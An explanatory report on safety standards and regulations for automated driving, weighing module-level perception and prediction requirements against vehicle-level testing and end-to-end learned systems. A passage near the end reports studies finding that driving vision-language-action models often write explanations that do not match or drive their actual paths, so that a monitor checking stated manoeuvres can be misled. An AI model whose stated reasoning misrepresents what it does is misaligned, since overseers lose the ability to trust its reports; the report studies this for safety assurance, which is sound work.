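ISO 26262 also allows engineers to divide a requirement between independent channels. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one channel can carry the full ASIL D requirement while the other is only QM. Suppose a lidar channel has the ASIL D requirement to stop the car for any obstacle, and a QM camera channel only supplies the object's class. If the camera software labels a pedestrian as a parked vehicle, the predictor may forecast that she will stay where she is. The car may then start braking only when she is already in its path, even though no part has broken down and the lidar channel has met its requirement.

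*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies of perception to argue that QM parts can create unacceptable risks. It concludes that developers need to reanalyse these parts when they apply the newer AI standards.

### Insufficient performance has its own vocabulary

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the system is broken. Its examples of causes include a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or the environment, and weaknesses in fusion rules (ISO, 2022). This is close to what people mean when they ask for a robustness standard for perception.

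The standard describes how a weakness in one element can become a hazard. If the detector misses the pedestrian carrying the large cardboard box, the resulting object list without her is an "output insufficiency". There is no hazard if the planner still receives her lidar points as an unclassified obstacle and stops the car. If the lidar filter has also removed those points, the car may hit her. ISO calls a weakness that causes harm only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere a multiple-point functional insufficiency. To use these terms, an engineer has to check what the rest of the system does with a bad output.

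ISO 21448 contains module-specific requirements, at least for evidence. It has separate clauses on verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, followed by one on the integrated system. But none of these clauses has prediction or localisation in its title. A company could verify its predictor with sensing, because the predictor adds to the description of the scene, or with planning, because the planner depends on it. In either case, an assessor would have to check that the company had verified the predictor.

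The standard lets the developer choose the numbers in acceptance criteria and validation targets. For example, an acceptance criterion might be one accident per "X km", and a validation target might be an endurance run of "Y" hours. These criteria apply to the vehicle, so the developer has to work out what they imply for a detector. The standard's bibliography includes a method for doing this, proposed by Vaicenavicius and colleagues. Neither the standard nor this method provides a ready-made limit like the alert limits for localisation.

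### Learned components and the whole system

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts built with machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard and lets ISO publish guidance while a field is still changing. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned part from those of the surrounding system, then show that the data, training and tests are good enough to meet them.

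The specification's main addition is its attention to data. If a vehicle's safety depends on detecting pedestrians at up to 40 m in rain, for example, the developers would have to specify how many rainy scenes the training and test data need, at what distances, and with which postures and carried objects. If nobody recorded people side-on in the rain, that is a safety problem even if the detector's average score is excellent. The specification applies equally to learned detectors, predictors and planners. It includes robustness among the properties developers may need to specify, but leaves them to decide how much is enough.

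ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, covers the whole automated driving system, from choosing an acceptable level of risk to monitoring the system on the road. Ward, in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, calls it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of such systems. It applies to Level 3 systems, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need nobody to take over within their operational design domain. Ward works for HORIBA MIRA, a consultancy that led the British delegation and sells training in the standard, so he has an interest in its success.

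The contents page of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists "verification of elements" as an example solution, separate from the clause that contains the requirements for verification. The details are in an informative annex, which companies don't have to follow. The annex on artificial intelligence is also informative. ISO intends the document for suppliers of components and subsystems as well as carmakers, but it gives suppliers more guidance than requirements.

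### Arguments and disturbances

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, comes closest to treating each module separately. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who criticised Waymo's quick fixes. The standard requires a safety case that addresses a list of topics, including sensing, perception, machine learning, prediction, planning and control. For perception, a developer has to argue, among other things, that the software's categories cover what the car will meet in its operational design domain. If the categories omit smoke or flood water, an assessor should notice before the car encounters either.

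Such a standard requires a developer to explain why its prediction performance is acceptable, and an independent assessor checks the explanation. Two companies can give good explanations for very different limits. This is reasonable if one runs a 30 km/h shuttle and the other a motorway lorry, but it makes their evidence hard to compare.

ISO 34502 divides the difficulties a vehicle meets into perception disturbances (such as low sun behind a stopped lorry), traffic disturbances (such as a car cutting in) and vehicle-control disturbances (such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice). These categories roughly match the modules, except that a cut-in tests prediction and planning together. The tester still judges the whole vehicle, by whether it avoids collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have foreseen and prevented.

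This approach can find weaknesses in a module without specifying how the module works. Testers can also look for errors that combine, for example by having a car cut in while the sun is low. However, the number of tests grows quickly. With 20 disturbances of each of the three kinds, there are 60 tests of single disturbances, 1,200 of pairs and 8,000 of all three kinds together, even without varying speeds and distances. The standard also applies only to motorways and similar limited-access roads, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars.

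### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for GTR 26, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

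Adoption did not put the rules into force everywhere. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice formally informed governments of Regulation 185, and the underlying agreement gives them six months from notification to object. Each party to the global regulation must decide separately how to bring it into national law.

Both sets of rules require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring in service. A safety management system is the organisation, responsibilities and procedures through which a manufacturer controls risk. The driving duties apply to the vehicle as a whole. In the draft that Sidley reviewed, the system must not cause a collision and must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving. The second duty is the closest to a perception requirement, but it sets no threshold and does not separate detection from response. Sidley adds that the draft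 does not set objective, quantitative performance requirements or mandate any technology.

A few provisions do concern the system's internal design. An amendment of June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how the safety case describes the response to failures, such as fallback operation, redundancy or diverse systems. A manufacturer that relies on independent camera and lidar channels would have to explain them in that description. But the provision concerns failures, so it may not cover a detector that works as built and still misses a pedestrian. The manufacturer would have to address that risk elsewhere in the safety case.

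The same amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. For example, a simulator that gives the planner perfect object lists cannot support a claim about perception, and an assessor can now ask the manufacturer to state that limitation in writing.

### What the guidance adds

The UN working party has also written guidance that explains the rules without adding obligations. It sent the document to the main forum in November 2026, aiming for adoption in March 2027. Several proposals for the guidance, made in spring 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, show how assessors might examine a module.

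The European Commission proposed that assessors judge test coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. The list doesn't include individual modules, so a manufacturer could cover all four areas thoroughly without reporting how often its perception module misses pedestrians.

Another Commission proposal concerns confirmatory tests, which assessors run to check the manufacturer's claims. Assessors may consider the system description and the claims in the safety case when they choose scenarios. For example, if a manufacturer claims that the car can stop safely without its cameras, an assessor could cover the cameras and watch what the car does. This would test one part of perception, although the car would pass or fail based on how it drives.

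The standards body SAE proposed the requirement that bears most directly on individual modules. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision involving the automated system during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. Leaving the cause blank, as is common in American recall reports, would not satisfy this requirement. The proposal applies only to collisions before approval, and the rules for monitoring in service cover later ones.

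That monitoring also starts with the car's outward behaviour. The Commission tested two possible warning signs on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and the time to a possible collision did so with 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Regulators can apply these measures to any make of car, but the measures would show that a new detector was missing more pedestrians only if the car's distance to the vehicle ahead or time to collision had already worsened.

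Regulation 185, which sets vehicle-level rules, contains requirements that have no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions that match no requirement, according to a British paper of September 2026. Governments would probably want to resolve these mismatches before they add rules for five modules.

### The European Union, China and the United States

The European Union had rules before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and the current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. It also focuses on the vehicle. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reprints parts of an early draft, which required the system to choose a suitable path and speed and to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front. These are planning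 tasks, but an assessor can check them without knowing whether the car has a separate planner.

Great Britain is also writing broad safety principles, and officials will use the final version to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may be used on the roads. The government published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation.

China may end up with the most detailed rules of the major markets. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that the Chinese regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The January minutes don't specify what the extra provisions cover. They could include tests of perception, or they could just be more detailed tests of the vehicle. After the vote in June, China said it was willing to implement the global rules.

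The United States had no federal regulation specifically for the safety of automated driving systems at the end of 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the country, as a party to the global agreement, is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of GTR 26, or to notify the UN forum if it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case depends on an assessor's judgement.

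A fixed threshold, for a module or for the vehicle, would suit American law better, but NHTSA's plans concentrate on the vehicle and the company. On 31 July 2026 the agency asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, and it will accept them until at least 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposed chapters, which include safety cases, behavioural competencies, road works and encounters with emergency services. No chapter is devoted to perception or prediction, although several would touch on both.

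The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. Until this or a similar bill passes, the strongest federal tool is the recall. A recall can address a single module, as when Zoox corrected its overconfident predictor, but it comes only after the company or the agency has found a defect in vehicles already built.

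### The case for rules on single modules

No government seems to be asking for a legal limit on missed pedestrians or inaccurate predictions. The UN group's work list for its next phase includes safety cases, remote assistance and end-to-end systems, but has no item for perception or prediction. Support for module-specific requirements comes mostly from engineers, and there is more support for requiring evidence about each module than for setting pass marks.

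Safety cases are hard to compare when manufacturers measure perception differently. Suppose two manufacturers each report that perception misses 5% of pedestrians. One counts everyone within 40 m at the confidence threshold used in the car, while the other counts only fully visible people and uses no threshold. On the road, the second detector could miss far more people than the first. A common method would let an assessor compare the two even if the law set no maximum miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues want to go further, with a public debate on perception's share of the permitted risk.

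A supplier may sell the same perception software to several carmakers, each responsible for defending it in its own safety case. Existing vehicle law already allows some parts, such as lights and tyres, to be approved separately from the car. In an October 2026 paper, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined whether Regulation 185 could allow this for a complete automated driving system. They listed independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as benefits.

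The paper acknowledges that requirements may be hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that one party may withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility may be unclear. It suggests that both share the duties of the safety management system and that testers still validate the driving system in each vehicle. All these difficulties would be greater for a single module. For example, a supplier of perception software may not know how late the customer's planner brakes, whereas a supplier of a complete driving system controls its own planner.

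Existing standards partly address this problem without new law. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part before it knows the final vehicle, if the supplier states its assumptions and the carmaker checks them. ISO 21448 has sections on parts developed this way and on work divided between companies. For example, a supplier could promise a certain detection range for cars that can brake at 6 m/s² or more, and the carmaker would be responsible for meeting that braking requirement. But this protects the public only if somebody checks that the assumptions still hold after each update.

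The most practical argument for module tests is that they find problems sooner. A company can run a new detector on old recordings overnight, long before it has driven enough to notice a rise in close calls. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives another reason to make analysis of each module compulsory, which is that a company relying on a part's QM rating may never examine that part closely. Requiring companies to analyse every learned part would address this without setting a threshold.

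The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, wants regulators to set more of the numerical safety requirements, although its argument concerns the whole vehicle rather than individual modules. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, ETSC objects in principle to manufacturers setting acceptable safety levels. Together with groups for cyclists and pedestrians, it also complained that the draft EU tests assumed unrealistically low walking and cycling speeds. Any fixed test, including one for perception or prediction, carries a similar risk. If the test pedestrians all walk slowly, a tracker that underestimates the speed of a running child can pass.

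### The case against

Opponents of detailed rules argue that the technology is changing too fast for them. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) advised against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles for this reason, and because the industry had no standard method of showing that such vehicles were safe. It recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case report instead. The lack of a standard method is a slightly weaker reason now that ISO/TS 5083 has been published, but that document also leaves companies free to choose their methods.

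OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, the European association of suppliers, both welcomed the UN rules for combining a safety case with flexibility for innovation. CLEPA's support is notable because its members are the ones who would benefit from being able to sell a certified module to any carmaker, although they would also have to pay for the tests and accept more of the legal responsibility.

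The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2021) objected to the EU draft's fixed minimum time to collision for manoeuvres such as lane changes. A fixed time can be too strict at low speed and too lax at high speed. Suppose a rule required a car to keep at least three seconds from a stationary obstacle, and the car had a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s². At 10 km/h, the rule would require 8.3 m, about four times the 2 m the car needs to stop. At 130 km/h, it would require 108 m, but the car needs 127 m. A formula based on stopping distance would solve this problem for a vehicle. A limit for perception would need the same formula, plus the delays of every later module.

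The range of vehicles makes a single limit still harder to choose. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A lorry braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 31 m to stop, 8 m more than the car in the earlier examples. A requirement to confirm pedestrians at 25 m would be too lax for the lorry and stricter than necessary for a shuttle limited to 30 km/h.

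A rule about modules could also make one design a legal requirement. If a regulation limited how often a tracker may lose a pedestrian, the limit could not apply to the predictor in *RealTraj*, which works directly from detections and has no tracker. A developer might then add a tracker just to pass the test. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, describes the UN approach as technology-neutral and based on performance. The mandate for the next phase requires new proposals to be both, so a rule that only one architecture could meet would be hard to reconcile with it.

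The Netherlands proposed another way to regulate artificial intelligence in vehicles in a paper of October 2026. Companies would need an AI management system to control how they handle data, train and check their models, and monitor them on the road. According to the paper, this would avoid the need for test procedures for particular AI products and for a new approval every time a model is updated. The approach would suit software that changes every few weeks much better than a certificate for one version. But it would depend heavily on the auditor, because a company can follow a good procedure and still produce a detector that misses people with cardboard boxes.

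The most serious technical objection to certifying modules separately is that modules that each pass can still fail together. Suppose a woman will be standing 2 m outside the car's path in three seconds. A perception certificate allows a speed error of 0.5 m/s, which can shift her forecast position by 1.5 m over that time. A prediction certificate, based on tests with perfect tracks, allows a further error of 1 m. Either error alone would leave her forecast position outside the path, but together they can put it half a metre inside, making the car brake hard unnecessarily.

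Engineers could tighten both limits until their sum was safe, or include typical tracking errors in the prediction test. Learned components make even this difficult. *Complementary discussion*, a review of methods for assuring automated driving, warns that small changes in such a component's input can produce large changes in its output. The errors then no longer simply add up, and a predictor that tolerated the tracking errors in the test may not tolerate slightly different ones on the road. The review therefore considers highly dependable monitoring necessary, including software that detects inputs unlike the training data.

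This objection is much weaker against a duty to report module results than against a certificate that replaces vehicle tests. An assessor who receives the miss rate, the speed errors and the vehicle test results can still reject a car whose modules all look good. To require module results in a common format, governments would have to agree on what to measure and at which point in the software. The UN group has not yet listed that question. Its next phase was due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft proposals to follow by January 2029.

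## Systems trained end to end, without fixed module boundaries

A rule that requires a detector's miss rate makes sense only if the car has a detector and the rest of its software acts on the detector's output. Some newer systems have no detector, and in others the detector's list of objects may have little effect on the car's path.

Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that turned a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse range image into a steering direction without first producing a list of objects. Later systems vary much more. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end if its developers optimise it as a whole for the final action or path, whatever intermediate parts it contains. That definition covers several designs, and an assessor has different things to test in each.

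### From jointly trained modules to a single model

Developers can build separate modules and then train them together. In *MIND-Stack* (2025), for example, control errors help correct the localisation module during training, but the module still passes on values that people can read.

UniAD, published in 2023, is a single network with parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. Engineers can read its object boxes and forecasts. However, *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) explains that the parts of such a network pass one another learned feature vectors, which are rows of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. The network produces the boxes from these vectors, and the planner also uses them.

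Other models take in sensor data and output only a path. They may still use perception software during training. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, use an object detector to teach a driving network which scenes call for similar driving, then discard the detector. This method raised one model's score on a difficult benchmark from 46.3 to 47.7, but the system in the car still produces no object list to test.

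Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also produce text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo processes the camera images, outputs a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", and then generates a path. The sentence is readable, but it describes far less than an object list does.

### What the companies say they build

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system whose components exchange learned features and train together, but which also outputs objects and road layout in readable form. The component that generates the path appears to use both the features and the readable outputs, so a pedestrian missing from the object list could still affect the driving through the features. A separate onboard layer checks each path.

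Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a large collection of specialised modules becomes unmaintainable, and that a single network from pixels to steering makes it hard to understand how the system reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said the company had found pure end-to-end systems "not able to meet our safety bar", according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He gave no figures, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours also work to its advantage, given its long head start.

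The same article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. This is a journalist's summary, and the three companies' designs may differ in ways that matter to an assessor. NVIDIA's approach is better documented. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), a study with a co-author at NVIDIA, describes how developers train models like Alpamayo. They first train the model on annotated driving, then use reinforcement learning to improve its path. The second stage corrects the model's written reasoning mostly through the effect of that reasoning on the path.

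### What joint training changes

When developers train a detector separately, a missed car in a car park counts as much as a missed pedestrian in the road. Joint training gives each error a weight that depends on its effect. Let *θ* be the detector's adjustable values, *z* its output, *a* the planned path and *L* the driving error. Training then adjusts *θ* in proportion to

d*L*/d*θ* = (d*L*/d*a*) × (d*a*/d*z*) × (d*z*/d*θ*)

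The derivative d*a*/d*z* is large for the pedestrian but close to zero for the car in the car park, so training barely corrects the detector for missing that car. The detector may therefore get worse on average while the automated vehicle drives better, and a minimum recall requirement for all objects could count against a useful change.

Nothing in this formula keeps *z* readable, so developers usually add a penalty for detection errors and choose its weight, which can affect how well the system drives. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports that in VAD, a network similar to UniAD, the planning error was numerically much smaller than the perception error during training. Increasing the planning error's weight raised one version's driving score from 47.5 to 51.4 out of 100.

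Joint training can also preserve information that a fixed interface would lose, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. However, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the features before they reach the planner made driving in simulation more robust, even though detailed features tend to improve perception scores. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model can learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed and route while making little use of the camera images.

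The larger change for safety assurance is that engineers can no longer combine separate tests of the detector and the planner. Suppose a detector misses one critical pedestrian in 1,000, and a planner given correct object lists fails to stop for one in 10,000. If the planner acts only on the list, the car fails to stop for at most 11 in 10,000. In a network like UniAD, the planner takes feature vectors instead, and nobody can write down the correct ones. Engineers can still measure the detector's miss rate, but they can't measure the planner's failure rate on correct input, so they can't add the two.

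### Detected, then hit

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested whether UniAD and VAD avoid the objects they detect. They used software that learns a scene from recorded drives and renders new camera images as the simulated car moves. They placed another vehicle so that, if the car held its course, it would hit the vehicle in about four seconds. The vehicle stood still, approached head-on or crossed from the side. The tests used 14 recorded scenes, with 100 runs of each scenario.

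They also built a very simple baseline for comparison. It uses the network's own object list and keeps a constant speed, braking if any object is within 2 m of the car's centre line and less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| System | Stationary vehicle | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, path straight from the network | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
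| UniAD with a collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, path straight from the network | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with a collision-avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Brake rule with UniAD's object list | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Brake rule with VAD's object list | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

At distances of 5 to 25 m, UniAD detected the stationary vehicle in at least 97% of cases and would have passed a perception test, yet the path taken directly from the network usually ran into the vehicle. UniAD's design includes the collision-avoidance step, so the fairer collision rate for the complete system is 34.8%, which is still more than three times that of the brake rule.

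The brake rule failed in every head-on and side test. Braking alone cannot prevent a head-on crash, but it can reduce the impact speed. The benchmark scores a crash as 4(1 − *v*/*v*₀), where *v* is the impact speed and *v*₀ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. The brake rule averaged 1.80 with UniAD's list, which implies that it cut the head-on impact speed by about 45%. UniAD's own path averaged 0.10, which means the car hardly slowed.

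These networks are from 2023 and were trained on ordinary driving without collisions, so newer ones may do better. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) tested a later model on the same benchmark and still uses the two brake rules as the standard to beat for stationary obstacles. The tests also include no pedestrians, because the rendering software could not reproduce a moving body.

### Who drives better?

The benchmark Bench2Drive contains 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score combines progress with penalties for violations, and its success rate is the share of routes completed without a serious violation. *Bench2Drive-Plan* runs planners that receive the true positions of everything around the car and compares them with published results for end-to-end systems. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports the score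 of PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that also receives the true positions.

| System | Input | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rule-based planner) | True positions | 97.0 | Not given |
| HiP-AD (end-to-end) | Cameras | 86.8 | 69.1% |
| SimLingo (end-to-end, produces language) | Cameras | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| PLUTO (learned planner) | True positions | 64.7 | 35.9% |
| Drive-JEPA (end-to-end) | Front camera and car's own motion | 64.5 | 36.8% |
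| DriveTransformer (end-to-end) | Cameras | 60.2 | 35.9% |
| UniAD (end-to-end) | Cameras | 38.7 | 19.1% |

The best end-to-end systems beat PLUTO by more than 20 points, even though PLUTO is given perfect perception. The comparison includes no complete modular system with its own perception, so it does not show that end-to-end designs are better. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) notes that tests with perfect perception show only the upper limit of what a modular system can do. PLUTO and PDM-Lite both receive perfect information, but their scores differ by 32 points, which shows how much the result depends on the planner.

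SimLingo learned from the driving of PDM-Lite, a better teacher than many earlier systems had. The 220 routes are only about 150 m long, with one hazard each, and the success rates of HiP-AD and SimLingo differ by four routes.

Swapping parts between systems gives better evidence. Replacing PLUTO's true positions with learned features from VAD's cameras lowered PLUTO's score only from 64.7 to 61.4. Giving VAD's planner the true scene raised VAD's score from 44.3 to 48.8, while changing how VAD represents paths, weights its errors and filters its features raised the score to 56.4 without any true positions. In this simulator, planner design mattered more than perfect perception. Real streets are probably harder to perceive, and a car that loses only three points on average could still fail to detect a pedestrian.

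Small engineering choices can matter more than a system's nominal design. Diffusion Planner, for example, scored 37.8 when it received whole lanes and 58.8 when the researchers cropped each lane to the part near the car.

Kyber-E2E, a complete modular system despite its name, won the map track of the 2023 CARLA challenge. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes the system, whose modules the team developed independently on different data. The team acknowledged that the planner depended on accurate perception, especially in crowded scenes. The team planned to move to a fully end-to-end design.

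### Testing whether an output moves the path

If a network still produces an object list, an assessor can test the list and then test whether the objects on it influence the path. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, do the second part without retraining the network. They remove one object at a time from its internal features and measure how far the planned path moves. They then calculate from each object's position, speed and class how plausible it is that the object should matter. In simplified form, the score is

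suspicion = influence × (1 − plausibility)

Suppose a parked car well away from the road has an influence of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.05. Its suspicion score is 0.76, so the planner is relying on something it should ignore.

Guo and colleagues applied this to SparseDrive, another network with readable outputs. Objects that could matter had on average 9.5 times as much influence as objects that could not. But in some frames, an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual path error by less than 0.1 m, so the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary open-loop score.

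The suspicion score would not catch the failure in the collision tests, because a stationary vehicle in the car's path has high plausibility but almost no influence, which gives a score near zero. The benchmark has a separate index for how well the plan responds to relevant objects, and an assessor would need both. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no entry to remove, so neither measure replaces a detection test.

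With this approach, the requirements for missed objects, detection gaps and speed errors still apply, provided that a new requirement is added that the path must change when a relevant object appears or disappears. The assessor can no longer test the planner with perfect inputs, which also rules out the calculation that combines module failure rates. Retraining the network can change every part at once, so the tests of whether objects influence the path must be repeated after each update.

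### When the readable output is a sentence

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether four VLAs act on the reasons they write. They changed the meaning of a model's sentence, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and let the model generate a path from the edited text. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of this edit and compared the difference with the effect of blanking the cameras.

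Changing the meaning of the text moved the path of Alpamayo-1.5 by up to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average on the same scale was 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had an effect of 16%. The paths of those two models depended on some text being present but little on its meaning.

The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 is less damning than it looks, because the largest average shift was 0.64 m, a plausible size for a nudge within a lane. A simpler check gave a more worrying result. Among 155 scenes in which the model's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71, which is no better than chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of its original heading.

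AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, although editing the text hardly changed the path. The text and the path probably agree because both come from the same images. Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient to show that the reasoning determines the path, since a model can compute its path in another way and still produce a consistent explanation. They also compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the path often improved when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

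*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the car's path matches the stated manoeuvre during driving. This could catch many of Alpamayo's mismatches but would pass most of AutoVLA's sentences. Changing the scene gives stronger evidence. When Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of the camera images, the models stopped mentioning them, but the new path did not always follow the new explanation. A safety case should therefore not use a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" as evidence that the car detected the pedestrian and slowed for that reason.

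### A second system that checks the path

Another option is to let the learned system drive while a simpler one rejects unsafe paths. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified basic controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk. The brake rule in the collision tests is a crude example.

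The requirements for modules then apply to the checker instead, which has to detect objects, estimate their speed and either forecast or bound their movement. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that checking a path requires accurate predictions of other road users, which an end-to-end planner doesn't guarantee. If the checker has its own perception and a fixed braking rule, engineers can calculate its permitted detection gaps as they would for a modular car, and they no longer need to set such limits for the learned driver.

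How much safety a checker adds to a learned driver depends on whether the two fail independently, as with two sensor channels. Heavy smoke could make both fail, and a checker that uses the learned driver's object list will miss every object the driver missed.

Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop" that tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer also uses AI, so it needs its own safety evidence. Waymo described the layer in December 2025, and in 2026 its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes and onto a flooded road. A validation layer can reject such a path only if it detects the closure or the water and has a rule against driving there.

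Checkers can also cause harm by braking unnecessarily. At ten checks a second, a false alarm rate of one in a million means an unnecessary intervention about every 28 hours. The response to a failed check needs as much care as the check itself. In the collision tests, UniAD's collision-avoidance step sometimes steered the car into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that verifies paths before using them and brakes if it finds no acceptable path, but states that this braking does not carry the same assurance as a verified path.

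The lost evidence is mostly about ordinary driving. A proof that the checker prevents collisions when its assumptions hold does not show how often the learned driver needs correcting, whether it follows rules that are not built into the checker, or whether the car is too cautious.

### Testing only the vehicle

An assessor can also treat the software as one unit and test only how the car drives, which fits the system-level approach of the UN rules. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) sets out a safety case for end-to-end driving. It divides the top-level argument by stage of development (requirements, testing and use on the road) and records counterarguments that could defeat each claim.

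Systems trained end to end have no separate perception or prediction modules to set requirements for. Requirements for control still apply if the model outputs a path that a separate controller follows, and so do requirements for sensors, computers and brakes. Engineers can no longer trace a crash to a missed object or a bad forecast. They also lose most of the methods for finding rare failures with few resources. For example, they can't test how the system responds when an object goes undetected for five frames, because the system produces no detections to remove.

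Testers of an end-to-end system have to produce failures through the sensor images, so the simulator must generate realistic images. Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, based on comparing how its system drives in simulation and on the road, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, said that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on tests run in it. A high average is encouraging, but rare failures could be concentrated in the scenes that the simulator reproduces badly.

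If a system completes a thousand random scenarios without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the software version tested. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) argues that no set of tests can cover every way in which conditions such as visibility vary. It uses mathematical verification to bound how an end-to-end network steers in poor visibility, then uses the car's dynamics to work out what the bound for each frame means for a moving car. This provides a guarantee without separate modules, but only for steering. Verifying whether the car will stop for a pedestrian is much harder with this method, because somebody would first have to define mathematically which camera images contain a pedestrian.
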